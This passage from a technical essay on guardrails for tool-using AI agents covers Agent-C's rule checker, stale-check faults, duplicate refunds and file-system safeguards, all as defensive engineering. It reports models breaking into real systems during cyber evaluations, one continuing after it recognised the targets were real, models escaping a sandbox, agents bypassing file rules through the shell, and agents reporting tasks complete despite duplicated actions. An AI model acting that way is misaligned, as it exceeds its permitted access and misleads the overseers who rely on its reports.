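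The researchers also tried rejection sampling, in which the model generates whole outputs until one satisfies the rules. This made GPT-2 less accurate at estimating traffic than no enforcement, which they attribute to a distorted distribution. That explanation is surprising because rejection sampling preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid outputs. Those probabilities may have been poor for this task, in which case preserving them would not have helped. Step-by-step enforcement with the learned rules was more accurate, so changing the model's probabilities isn't always harmful.

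### Agent-C's rule language

Kamath and colleagues designed Agent-C for sequences of tool calls. A rule in its language combines five predicates, where P and Q stand for tools and c, c1 and c2 for conditions:

| Predicate | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before(P, c1, Q, c2) | If the agent calls P and c1 holds, an earlier call to Q satisfies c2 | Identify the owner before reading an order |
| After(P, c1, Q, c2) | If the agent calls P and c1 holds, a later call to Q satisfies c2 | Log every refund |
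| Seq(P, c1, Q, c2) | The trace contains a call to P that satisfies c1, followed by a call to Q that satisfies c2 | Identify a user and then read an order in every conversation |
| Forall(P, c) | Every call to P satisfies c | State a reason for every cancellation |
| Exists(P, c) | At least one call to P satisfies c | Save a summary at least once |

Before and Seq are easy to confuse. If the agent never reads an order, the conversation satisfies the Before rule in the table, because that rule applies only when such a call occurs. The same conversation breaks the Seq rule, which requires both calls.

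The conditions can refer to the results of earlier calls and to the shop's current data. For customers who identify themselves by email, the main part of Rule A is a Before rule with these parts:

```
P:   get_order_details
c1:  True
Q:   find_user_id_by_email
c2:  the search found a user, and that user owns the order
```

Setting c1 to True applies the rule to every order lookup. Agent-C tests c2 by checking whether the user id that the search returned matches the order's owner in the database, so the rule blocks Garcia's request to see Lee's order.

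The language has no operator for "in the very next call", although Kamath and colleagues say they could add one. Conditions also can't refer to results or data that don't exist yet. This excludes some negated rules, because "no earlier call did this" concerns only the past, but negating it inside a larger formula can create a condition on the future.

### Searching for a compliant continuation

Agent-C records each event in the trace as a tool name, its arguments, the relevant data just before the call and the call's result. It translates this record into a formula that specifies what happened at each position, and the rules into another that applies to any trace. A special end event must occur at some point, and no tool call can follow it.

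The solver could test whether the trace guarantees that every rule will hold, but almost no unfinished trace would pass, since the agent could always break a rule later. Agent-C instead tests whether

```
(the trace so far)  and  (the specification)
```

is satisfiable. If it is, at least one way of continuing the run satisfies every rule. This corresponds to the earlier distinction between rules that a run has violated and rules that are still open.

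In one example from the benchmark, a customer named Aarav Anderson gave his name, zip code and order number, and asked to exchange two kettles. The small model Qwen3-8B first proposed `get_order_details`. The trace had no earlier calls, so this call would have been at position 0. Rule A requires a successful search at an earlier position, and there was none, so no continuation could repair the violation and the solver returned "unsatisfiable". The model then called `find_user_id_by_name_zip`. With that result at position 0, the order lookup at position 1 satisfies the rule.

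With an After rule, by contrast, if the agent makes a refund at position 4, the solver can add a hypothetical log entry at position 5 and return "satisfiable". Letting the solver fill in unknown values was dangerous in the earlier gift card check because the missing fact already had a true value. Here it is intended, because the unknown is the agent's future behavior. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds the end event, which prevents the solver from adding any more hypothetical calls.

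### Backtracking and re-prompting

For models whose weights are public, Agent-C controls generation directly:

1. The model writes a tool's name. If it writes ordinary text instead, Agent-C checks whether the run may end.
2. The model writes the arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C deletes that argument and has the model write it again.
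3. When the call is complete, Agent-C runs the database queries that the rules for this tool need.
4. The solver checks the trace with the new call added. If it returns "satisfiable", the call goes to the tool runner.
5. Otherwise, Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty that discourages the model from writing the same violation.

After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C abandons the current step and adds an error message to the model's context. The solver has a two-minute limit, and a timeout blocks the call because calls are allowed only when the solver returns "satisfiable".

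Kamath and colleagues write that Agent-C can check even a partial call. But in the published algorithm, the solver runs only after the last argument, and earlier tests check only syntax and types. Agent-C therefore lets the model write the payment method, then tests the whole call and deletes it if it breaks a rule, whereas NetNomos masks digits token by token.

For models that run on a company's servers, Agent-C can't do this, because commercial providers don't expose the probabilities of all possible tokens. Instead, it lets the model write a complete output, applies the same type checks and solver query, and resends the whole prompt if the call doesn't pass.

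Agent-C runs during generation but can use information from outside the text. Before the solver runs, read-only functions written by the tools' developers fetch whatever the rules mention, such as an order's owner or payment method. Agent-C can therefore tell Garcia's order from Lee's, whereas a grammar for order numbers would accept both. A check during generation can query the same database as one that runs afterwards, so it can have the same information.

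### Benchmark results

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, with a judge model called DynaGuard and with an unrestricted agent on the ordinary retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. Each cell gives conformance followed by utility, which counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule:

| Tasks and model | Agent-C | AgentSpec | DynaGuard | No guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
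| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 100% / 53.3% | 84.1% / 37.4% | 77.1% / 9.6% | 37.7% / 25.5% |
| Retail, Qwen3-8B | 100% / 42.1% | 85.8% / 29.4% | 69.2% / 7.2% | 23.5% / 11.3% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 100% / 35.8% | 79.3% / 38.7% | 69.4% / 17.0% | 35.3% / 17.3% |
| Airline, Qwen3-8B | 100% / 39.3% | 65.3% / 26.7% | 65.8% / 16.8% | 34.7% / 12.0% |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 80.5% | not tested | not tested | 93.0% / 76.5% |
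| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 43.5% | not tested | not tested | 70.0% / 42.0% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 100% / 73.6% | not tested | not tested | 91.9% / 71.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 100% / 42.8% | not tested | not tested | 71.3% / 38.0% |

As with the earlier guards, Agent-C's perfect conformance follows from its design. Agent-C also had the highest utility in every case except the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, where AgentSpec completed 38.7% of tasks within the rules and Agent-C 35.8%, even though about one in five AgentSpec runs broke a rule. The difference is equivalent to between one and two tasks out of 50, and the paper doesn't explain it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Agent-C led on the same tasks by almost 13 percentage points, so airline results from a single model deserve little weight.

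AgentSpec's lower conformance may also be due more to the rules written for it than to the framework. In the adversarial task about a stranger's laptop, AgentSpec let the agent attempt to read the order because it didn't check who owned the order. But one of AgentSpec's Python predicates could have made the same database query as Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for both systems, and a fuller set for AgentSpec would probably have narrowed the gap.

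Kamath and colleagues left AgentSpec and DynaGuard out of the tests with Claude and GPT-5 because neither can guarantee conformance, so it is unclear whether Agent-C has any advantage over a simple rule engine when the model is strong. Its advantage over no guardrail was modest on ordinary tasks. In their ICLR abstract, they report that average utility rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. These figures match the task-weighted averages of the results above, but another version of the abstract gives higher figures that don't match them.

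The difference was larger when customers tried to make the agent break the rules. Of 17 adversarial retail tasks, the unrestricted Claude agent followed the rules in four and completed the harmful action in five. With Agent-C, no run broke a rule or completed a harmful action.

### The value and cost of backtracking

To measure what backtracking contributes, Kamath and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B both ways. The token counts are averages each time the agent called the model:

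| Tasks | Method | Utility | Input tokens | Output tokens | Rejected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Backtracking | 42.1% | 4,156 | 359 | 18 |
| Retail | Re-prompting | 36.5% | 5,437 | 600 | 257 |
| Airline | Backtracking | 39.3% | 3,885 | 415 | 23 |
| Airline | Re-prompting | 36.7% | 6,522 | 899 | 498 |

In Agent-C, backtracking somewhat improved utility and saved up to 40% of the input tokens and 54% of the output tokens. Conformance was 100% with both methods because both use the same solver query to check whether a call may run. The protection against forbidden calls therefore comes from this check rather than from control over the model's tokens.

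The check still takes time. Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds on an ordinary task with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no guardrail. Agent-C added 44% to the unrestricted agent's time, which Kamath and colleagues call a modest overhead. The smaller models slowed down more. On retail tasks, Qwen3-8B took more than twice as long with Agent-C (331 seconds) as without it (149). The published times don't separate the solver's work from repeated generation or longer conversations, so it's hard to say how much a faster solver would help.

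### The soundness theorems

Kamath and colleagues prove two main results. First, if a trace complies with the specification and Agent-C lets a tool call through, the trace still complies after that call. Second, every run that ends normally complies with the specification. Like LeanGuard's proof, both results take the recorded facts and the formulas as given. They also cover only tool calls, so an agent that promises a customer a PayPal refund in a message breaks no formula until it tries to make the payment.

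The word "complies" has a weaker meaning here than it might seem, because an unfinished trace complies if some continuation would satisfy the rules. Suppose the shop adds a tool called `log_refund` and this rule:

```
after(
  return_delivered_order_items(order_id=o1), True,
  log_refund(order_id=o2), o1 == o2
)
```

If the agent makes a refund while the logging service is down, the trace still complies, because a later call to `log_refund` could satisfy the rule. The solver has no information about whether the service would accept that call, so the trace remains compliant for as long as the conversation lasts.

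If the agent then tries to finish without calling `log_refund`, the run ends in an error state, which the second theorem doesn't cover. Both theorems still hold, even though the customer has received a refund that was never logged.

The outcome is arguably worse if the agent does call `log_refund` and gets an error. An After rule can't refer to the result of the later call, so the failed call satisfies the rule and the run can end normally without a log entry. A builder can partly fix this with a Before rule, which can refer to earlier results. For example, the rule could block each new refund until the agent has successfully logged the previous one. But this doesn't ensure that the last refund of a conversation is logged.

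A similar gap affects the call that Agent-C is currently checking. Agent-C reads the shop's data before the call and receives the result only after the tool has run. If `return_delivered_order_items` calculates the refund itself and pays out too much, the check can't catch the error in time. The proof excludes such results. No rule may refer to the result of the call it applies to, so adding that result to the trace can't break a rule. A later Before rule could detect the overpayment and block further actions, but only after the refund had been paid.

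The guarantee also depends on the data that Agent-C reads, and Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes that data during the run.

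## When the facts behind a check are wrong or out of date

If a recorded fact is false, a solver can apply Rule B correctly and still allow a refund that breaks the rule. This can happen because nobody recorded the fact, a model or sensor misread it, it changed after the check, or the agent is working in an environment its builders didn't have in mind. These causes need different remedies, so an engineer investigating a bad refund has to find out which one caused it.

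### Missing and misread facts

Suppose a customer disputes a charge with her bank, and the bank returns her money. A week later, she asks the shop's agent for a refund on the same order. The shop uses a check to prevent refunds of more than the customer paid. But the bank's notice is still in an accountant's inbox, so the database shows a full payment and no refund, and the check lets the agent refund her a second time.

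LeanGuard treats missing data as an error, but that precaution wouldn't help here because no field in the order record is empty. Only somebody who knows about the dispute could tell that the record is incomplete. The shop has to get the bank's notices into the database, because changing the formula can't make up for missing information.

A sensor can also put a false fact into the database. If a courier scans the wrong label, the shop's records show a parcel as delivered while it is still in the van. A refund request for that parcel then passes the rule that only delivered orders can be returned.

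Language models misread conversations in a similar way. A customer might write "not the gift card, the other one", and a model that fills in the check's variables might record the gift card as her choice. Small error rates add up when a check needs several facts. If a model gets each of three facts right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, all three are right in 0.98³, or about 94%, of checks. The false facts in the other 6% don't always change the decision. A builder can avoid many of these errors by taking facts from records where possible and otherwise having the customer press a button.

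### Agent-C's assumption about the shop's data

Agent-C takes its facts about orders and payments from functions that query the shop's data directly, so a model doesn't have to interpret them. But Kamath and colleagues assume that this data is globally consistent and that no other process modifies it.

Global consistency means that all programs reading a value at the same moment get the same answer. Many shops keep several copies of a database to spread the load, and a copy can lag behind the original. A query to a lagging copy returns an old value even if it runs immediately before the refund.

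The other half of the assumption means that only the agent's own tool calls change the data, as in the paper's formal model. Under this assumption, the facts that Agent-C reads when it checks a refund are still true when the refund runs. The assumption holds in the original τ-bench, so Agent-C's results there didn't test it, but it doesn't hold in a working shop.

When the assumption fails, the soundness theorem remains true but no longer protects the shop. The theorem covers only the trace, whose entries record the facts that Agent-C read before each call. If the payment record changes after Agent-C reads it, the entry keeps the old value and still satisfies the formula. The refund then breaks Rule B, but an auditor who replays the trace will find that the trace complies.

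Agent-C also runs the solver between reading the facts and passing the call to the tool runner. The solver has a two-minute limit, so if the formula is hard, the facts could change during a delay of up to two minutes.

The rule's author has some control over how old the facts are. In Agent-C's language, `state` queries the data when the check runs, whereas `output` refers to the result of an earlier call, which may be many minutes old. `output` suits Rule A, because later events don't change the fact that an identification succeeded. For Rule B, the author should use `state`, since a gift card that was in the customer's profile ten minutes ago may no longer be there.

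### A payment record that changes in eight seconds

Mia Garcia asks for a refund to a gift card in her account. To save a query, the guard takes its facts from the agent's last lookup, and the refund tool doesn't repeat the check. Meanwhile, the fraud team discovers that somebody bought the gift card with a stolen credit card.

| Time | Agent and guard | Garcia's payment record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | `get_user_details` returns her payment methods, and the guard stores them | Gift card listed |
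| 0.1 s | The model starts working out its next step | Gift card listed |
| 5.0 s | The model is writing the refund call | Fraud team removes the gift card |
| 7.9 s | The guard compares the call with the stored list and allows it | No gift card |
| 8.0 s | The refund tool pays the gift card | No gift card |

The guard evaluated the rule a tenth of a second before the refund, using facts that were eight seconds old. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. An eight-second gap is realistic for an agent, because *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a single reasoning step of a language model at 5 to 15 seconds.

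The risk depends on how often the record changes. Suppose that changes that would make the refund forbidden occur at random, one an hour on average. The chance of at least one such change in a gap of t seconds is

```
P = 1 − e^(−t/3600)
```

For a gap of eight seconds, P is about 0.0022, or 0.22%. In 100,000 calls, some 220 would rest on a stale check.

One change an hour is a lot for a customer's gift card but plausible for a price or a stock level. If the record changes only once every 30 days, the same gap produces a stale check in about 0.3 of every 100,000 calls. If it changes hourly and the check uses facts read 20 minutes earlier, at the start of the conversation, the chance of a stale check is 28%.

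The formula also assumes that the changes are unrelated to the conversation. A customer with a problem may write to the agent, phone the shop and edit the order online within a few minutes, and a dishonest customer can choose when to make a change. An average over all records underestimates the risk in these cases.

### Stale checks in tool-using agents

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how often an agent's task leaves room for this fault. They took the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use banking, messaging, travel and office tools, and removed those that test a different kind of attack or have fewer than two tool calls. They labelled 56 of the remaining 66 tasks (85%) as possibly vulnerable, meaning that one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it being unchanged.

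The 85% figure covers cases where a check could be stale, not cases where the agent acted wrongly. It is high because most useful work with tools consists of reading something and then acting on it, so a shop could hardly avoid the problem by giving its agent different tasks.

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model. In one, a model rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, probably because the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools.

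Lilienthal and Hong also built a monitor that stops the agent and alerts the user when it is about to make a risky pair of calls. GPT-4o had classified the pairs beforehand from the tools' descriptions. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference sequences and 14% in the sequences the agent planned itself. They attribute the low rates to the descriptions, which contain neither the user's request nor the agent's plan. For example, reading a calendar and then sending an invitation is risky only if the invitation relies on a free slot.

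The third defence joined two calls into one tool, so that the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. In the messaging environment, this shortened the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Another program can still easily change a record in that time, so the tool is not atomic in the usual sense that nothing can come between its steps, although Lilienthal and Hong call it atomic. Developers also have to write any decision between the two calls into the tool's code.

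With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If each of the 66 tasks ran once, the number fell from about eight runs to five, which is too few to show much. The 12% comes from a different measure than the hand labels, so it doesn't contradict the 85%.

### Stale checks in browser agents

Jiang and colleagues changed the facts during the run when they tested ten open-source web-browsing agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. The page could change after the agent read it but before it acted. The changes affected the layout, the data on the page, or something with a time limit, such as a one-time password. In one task, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding.

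All ten agents failed when data changed or a time limit expired. Seven also failed when the layout changed, because they click on a screen position, where a different button may now be. The other three select a button by its identity within the page, so a new layout doesn't redirect them. Similarly, a refund call is safer with the identifier of a particular gift card, which keeps referring to that card, than with "default payment method", which refers to whatever the default is when the tool runs.

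Jiang and colleagues chose pages and sites that change at awkward moments, so the failures show how agents behave after a fact changes but not how often facts change in ordinary browsing.

Their defence records changes to the page while the model is thinking and checks the record immediately before the agent acts. If anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested it on one agent, running each of the 14 cases ten times and counting a case as a failure if any run went wrong. The failure rate fell from 100% to 0%. Adding a warning about page updates to the agent's prompt made no measurable difference, because the agent still based its decision on the old page.

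The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the action. If one relevant change occurred every hour, the check would be out of date in about four of every 100,000 calls, compared with 220 for the eight-second gap. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can also cancel an action. Their failure rate includes wrong actions but not unfinished tasks.

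### Permissions that outlive their reason

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, of which only these two study stale checks. Rashidi traces stale checks to a design defect that also affects other parts of agent security: "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". For example, an agent may keep a permission after finishing the subtask that needed it, or a program may approve a tool's description once and never check it again.

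The formula for Rule A has this defect too. "Once before" remains true until the conversation ends, even if Garcia logs out and somebody else continues on the same computer. The operator S ("since") can limit how long an identification lasts:

```
G ( read(o)  →  (not logged_out  S  identified(owner(o))) )
```

The agent may read an order only if it has identified the owner and nobody has logged out since. A monitor can check this rule only if logouts appear in the trace, so the runtime would have to record events from the website as well as the agent's tool calls.

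### From re-reading to a single transaction

The easiest remedy to add is re-reading the facts just before the action. In the timeline, the guard would query Garcia's payment record at 7.9 seconds, find no gift card and block the refund. It must query the main database, because a delayed copy might still list the card, and then evaluate the rule again with the new values. The record can still change unnoticed in the remaining tenth of a second.

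Version numbers can close this remaining gap. The database increases a record's version number whenever the record changes. The guard notes the number when it checks the refund, and the refund tool makes its change only if the number is still the same:

```
UPDATE profiles
SET    gift_card_balance = gift_card_balance + 120,
       version = version + 1
WHERE  user_id = 'mia_garcia_4516'  AND  version = 17;
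```

The database compares the version and changes the balance in one operation. If the fraud team has removed the card in the meantime, the version is 18 and the command changes nothing. The tool then reports that the refund didn't happen, and the guard reads the record again. If a program compares the versions first and sends the change as a separate command, the record can again change between the two steps.

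This method causes some unnecessary retries, because even a new postal address changes the version number of Garcia's profile. It also has to check the version of every record the rule depends on. Rule B depends on both the order and the profile, so the tool has to compare two version numbers in the same operation.

Jiang and colleagues propose something similar for browsers. An agent would submit an action with a precondition, such as the identity of the button it is about to press, and the browser would carry out the action only if the precondition still held. Browsers don't currently offer this, and a page keeps changing while an agent decides what to do.

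A lock prevents the change instead of detecting it. The guard locks Garcia's record, reads it, evaluates the rule and runs the refund, while any other program that wants to change the record waits. This avoids retries, but the wait can be long. If the agent took the lock when it first read the profile, the fraud team would have to wait while the model generated its output and perhaps while Garcia looked for her order number. The guard should therefore take the lock only when the call is ready to run.

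Locks usually have a time limit, in case the program that holds one crashes. A refund that takes longer than the limit continues without protection once the lock expires. A database enforces its own locks on every program that uses it, but a lock that the shop's application manages works only if every program acquires it before making changes. An old staff tool that writes directly to the database would bypass the application's lock.

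The most complete remedy is to put the check and the refund into a database transaction, a group of commands that takes effect either completely or not at all:

```
begin
  lock and read the order and Garcia's profile
  if Rule B does not hold: cancel
  add $120 to the gift card
  record the refund
commit
```

If the fraud team removes the gift card first, the transaction is cancelled because the card is gone. If the refund comes first, the fraud team has to wait and removes the card afterwards, so the card was still in Garcia's account when the shop paid.

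Wrapping the commands in a transaction may not be enough, because the default settings of many databases let another program change a record that the transaction has read but not written. The builder must lock such records, as above, or choose the strictest setting, serializable, which makes the result the same as if the transactions had run one after another.

The transaction makes this an effect-level check, because the rule now runs inside the refund tool or the database. A guard in front of the tool can still check the call earlier and give the agent a helpful explanation. Inside the transaction, ordinary code is better than an SMT solver for Rule B, since a slow solver would keep the records locked while it ran.

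### Refunds through an outside service

A transaction can protect a refund to the shop's own gift card because the card's balance is in the shop's database. For a credit card, the money moves through a payment provider and a bank, which keep their own records:

| Remedy | Refund to the shop's gift card | Refund to a credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | Leaves a short gap | Leaves a short gap, if the provider answers queries about the card |
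| Version number | Closes the gap | Works only if the provider accepts a condition with the refund |
| Lock | Closes the gap while the lock lasts | Covers the shop's records but not the bank's |
| One transaction | Closes the gap | Normally unavailable, since the shop's database can't undo the provider's payment |

The shop can still protect the facts it controls. In one transaction, it checks Rule B, records an instruction to pay the refund, and marks the order so nobody can change its payment method until the payment is complete. Another program then sends the instruction to the provider. The bank may close the credit card in the meantime. If it does, the provider has to reject the payment, and the shop has to find another solution with the customer.

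If an outside service offers none of these protections, the agent can still check the result afterwards. Jiang and colleagues suggest having a language model judge whether an action's outcome matches what the agent intended. This adds a model call at each step, and the judge can be wrong. The check may let the agent recover from a mistaken click, but it can't get back money that has already left the shop.

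### When the agent is not where it is supposed to be

Re-reading a fact doesn't help if its source is wrong. This happened in 2026 during security evaluations, in which a model tries to break into computers set up for the exercise. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner.

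The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on but decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already gained access. Anthropic considers the newest model's behaviour encouraging but cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

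A logical rule could have failed in the same way. Suppose the evaluators had allowed the model to break into a machine m only if it was part of the simulation:

```
G ( break_into(m)  →  simulated(m) )
```

If `simulated` had been defined as true for every machine the model could reach, on the assumption that the network was closed, the rule would have permitted all of these intrusions. A useful predicate has to distinguish one machine from another, for example by using a list of permitted targets. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look, and Anthropic thinks clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the model off the internet.

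A list of names might still not have been enough, because in one of the evaluations the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. The list would need the network addresses of the prepared machines, and the network itself would have to block all other addresses.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It contrasts them with a case OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models exploited an unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Anthropic's incidents the connection was already open, so the models didn't have to break out.

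Ariel Assaraf, head of the monitoring company Coralogix, describes a similar incident with Google's Gemini in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. By his second-hand account, a configuration error gave the agent internet access, and it entered three real systems before detecting the mistake. He argues that the agent needed controls outside the model, such as network isolation and credentials that work only for approved targets.

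The retail agent could face the same problem during testing. Suppose the shop tests it on a copy of the database and, to save time, doesn't require customers to confirm refunds there. The configuration file contains the line `environment = test`, and every check reads it correctly. But if somebody has left the live payment provider's key in the copy, the test refunds pay out real money, and re-reading the file won't reveal the mistake. It is safer to give the test agent a key that the live provider rejects, so that a wrong assumption about the environment causes an error instead of a payment.

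## Effects that the tool call does not show

A refund can break the shop's rules even if every fact used in the check is correct and current. Rule B limits one argument of a tool call, but the shop cares about where its money goes, which also depends on the tool's code, the payment service and the network. None of these appear in the call.

A guarantee about tool calls covers their real effects only under two conditions:

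1. Every real effect of a permitted call is among the effects that the specification assigns to that call.
2. No effect happens without a checked call.

For `return_delivered_order_items`, the assigned effects might be one payment of the right amount to the named payment method and a change in the order's status. A tool that refunds too much to the right card breaks the first condition. A staff script that issues refunds without going through the guard breaks the second, which security engineers call complete mediation. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their 1975 list of principles for protecting computer systems as the requirement to check every access to every object.

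Most specifications for agents do not state the assigned effects. Rule B, for example, names a payment method but leaves out the assumption that the tool will make the payment once.

### A refund that pays twice

Mia Garcia returns her order, and the agent proposes a $120 refund to the credit card she paid with. The payment service is slow that day:

| Time | Agent and guard | Payment service |
|---|---|---|
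| 0 s | The guard allows the refund | Receives the request |
| 30 s | The tool reports a timeout | Still working on the request |
| 32 s | The agent looks for a refund on the order | Has none on record |
| 35 s | The guard allows a second, identical call | Pays $120 |
| 90 s | The agent has told Garcia that the refund went through | Finishes the first request and pays another $120 |

Both calls satisfy Rule B, and the guard's facts were current each time. The refunds broke a different rule, the invariant that refunds for a return must never total more than the return's value. An auditor would not find the violation in the trace, because it records one refund as failed and the other as successful.

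*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes a tool's response channel, which carries its reply to the agent, from its effect channel, through which the action changes the world. A timeout means only that no reply arrived. For example, suppose a call to pay $120 times out and the payment goes through later. An agent that treats the timeout as "nothing happened" will wrongly record that the call had no effect.

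LeanGuard could have used its record of approved calls to block the second refund. But if the network had lost the first request, blocking the second would have left Garcia with no refund.

Checking more carefully before a retry doesn't solve the problem either, as *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves. After an agent requests a refund, the network may have lost the request, or the service may still be working on it. Until the service finishes, every query returns the same answer in both cases. An agent that always gets the refund paid after a lost request must eventually resend the request. If the original is in fact still in progress at that point, the agent will resend it anyway, and the service will pay both. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum processing time, and few do.

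Li measured how often agents duplicate actions in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and support tickets, and checked the agents' actions against a ledger of what the services had actually carried out. The study covered 25,930 runs with nine recent models. When only the reply went missing, leading models instructed to act exactly once duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. They duplicated an action in 56% of runs when the request was still in progress, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a shop can't rely on the agent to notice.

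The simulated refund tool, unlike the one in the timeline, was safe to call more than once, so Li's figures come from other actions. Those figures are relevant to a shop whose refund tool pays again on every call.

### Request keys

The payment service can prevent the second payment if each intended refund has a unique request key, which engineers call an idempotency key. The runtime creates a key such as `refund-W5490111-1` and sends it with every attempt at that refund. The service then follows two rules:

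```
key not seen before:  pay, and store the key with the result
key already stored:   return the stored result and pay nothing
```

In the timeline, the second attempt pays Garcia and stores the key. When the service gets to the first request, it finds the key and pays nothing. Each refund has one key and each key leads to at most one payment, so the invariant holds however often the agent retries. The service must look up and claim the key in one operation, as with the version numbers described earlier. Otherwise, two attempts that arrive together could both find the key unused.

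When Li's simulated services accepted keys for every action that changed data, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every run that still had duplicates, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried. It is therefore better for the runtime to attach the keys. With a guard that did this, 99% of runs completed the task without a duplicate. Waiting was less effective. In one of Li's conditions, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, and under the distribution Li used, about 13% of delayed requests would still be open after an hour.

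The runtime also has to build the key correctly. Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the agent, the action, its arguments and the current time period. If Garcia's first attempt falls just before the end of a period and the retry just after, the two attempts have different keys and the service pays twice. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes an interface for business software that requires a key for every change. It computes the key from selected arguments and stores it for 24 hours by default. A retry after that would pay again, and two genuine refunds with the same arguments within the 24 hours would count as one. Building the key from the shop's own record number for the return keeps separate refunds distinct, but the service still has to store the key for as long as anyone might retry.

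A key can also stop an agent from changing the refund between attempts. Li's billing service, like the payment company Stripe, rejects a request that reuses a key with different details, so a retry can't send the money to another card.

### An update that stops halfway

Suppose the return tool pays Garcia, adds the payment to the shop's ledger, and then changes the order's status from "delivered" to "returned". If the tool crashes before the last step, the ledger contains a refund for an order that still counts as delivered, so the next request to return it passes the rule that only delivered orders can be returned. If the tool changes the status first and then crashes, the guard refuses a retry and Garcia never gets her money. In both cases the original call satisfied every rule, but the half-finished update leaves the wrong order status for the next check.

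The tool's reply may not reveal the problem, because some services report success after completing only part of an action. Mansoor and colleagues therefore check the outcome against a postcondition, a statement that must be true after the action. For Garcia's return, it could be:

```
order.status = "returned"
and  ledger_entry exists
and  ledger_entry.amount = 120
and  ledger_entry.method = "credit_card_1"
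```

A check that only looked for a ledger entry would accept one without an amount. The verifier can return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false", because a recent change may not be visible yet. An engineer has to write the postcondition for each tool, because the call alone doesn't determine what counts as a complete result. Mansoor and colleagues report fewer duplicate actions and similar task success with their method, which combines postconditions with request keys. Their main comparison was small, with 300 runs on two simulated tasks using one model.

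A postcondition detects the inconsistency but doesn't repair it. If the order and the ledger are in one database, a transaction prevents the problem. If they are in separate systems, the tool can use a request key to resume at the step where it stopped.

*Cordon*, a system by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent works on a provisional copy of the data, while actions that reach the outside world wait in an outbox until the task is ready to commit. If the agent fails halfway, the system can discard the copy and leave no order half-changed. This suits tasks whose later steps don't need a reply from an outside service, such as a payment's confirmation number. The payment can also time out after it leaves the outbox, so the shop still needs request keys.

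### Tools that run programs

An engineer can list the intended effects of a refund tool, but this is much harder for a shell or code interpreter because the argument is itself a program. The program's effects depend on the files, settings and other software on the machine, and no analysis can predict them for every possible program. If the shop gives its agent a shell to prepare spreadsheets of returns, a call-level check receives the text of each command but no list of its effects.

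In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of misused file access by coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the others from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels. Confirmed harm was involved in 158 reports, and the others described possible attacks or weaknesses.

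Failures of existing guardrails contributed to 147 of the reports, with some overlap between three causes:

- In 77 reports, the rules covered the agent's built-in file tools but not its shell, so the agent could access the same files without a check. This is a failure of complete mediation.
- In 52 reports, a filter judged a command by its text. Different commands can have the same effect, and one command can have different effects in different settings, so permitted commands had effects that nobody had approved.
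- In 41 reports, a sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and connections, blocked legitimate work or left important files exposed inside it.

People mostly report failures they notice, so these numbers don't measure how often agents damage files. But they show that the agent's own account is a poor safeguard. In 68% of the reports of harm or attacks where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

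### Staged and reversible file changes

Zhong and colleagues propose YoloFS, a file system that checks what a command does to files rather than the command's text. It sits between the agent and the disk, so every file access passes through it, regardless of the command. It stores the agent's changes separately and applies them to the real files only when the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of changed files and can return to an earlier snapshot. Because reading a password cannot be undone, YoloFS pauses access to sensitive locations until the user decides, and denies it if the user doesn't answer.

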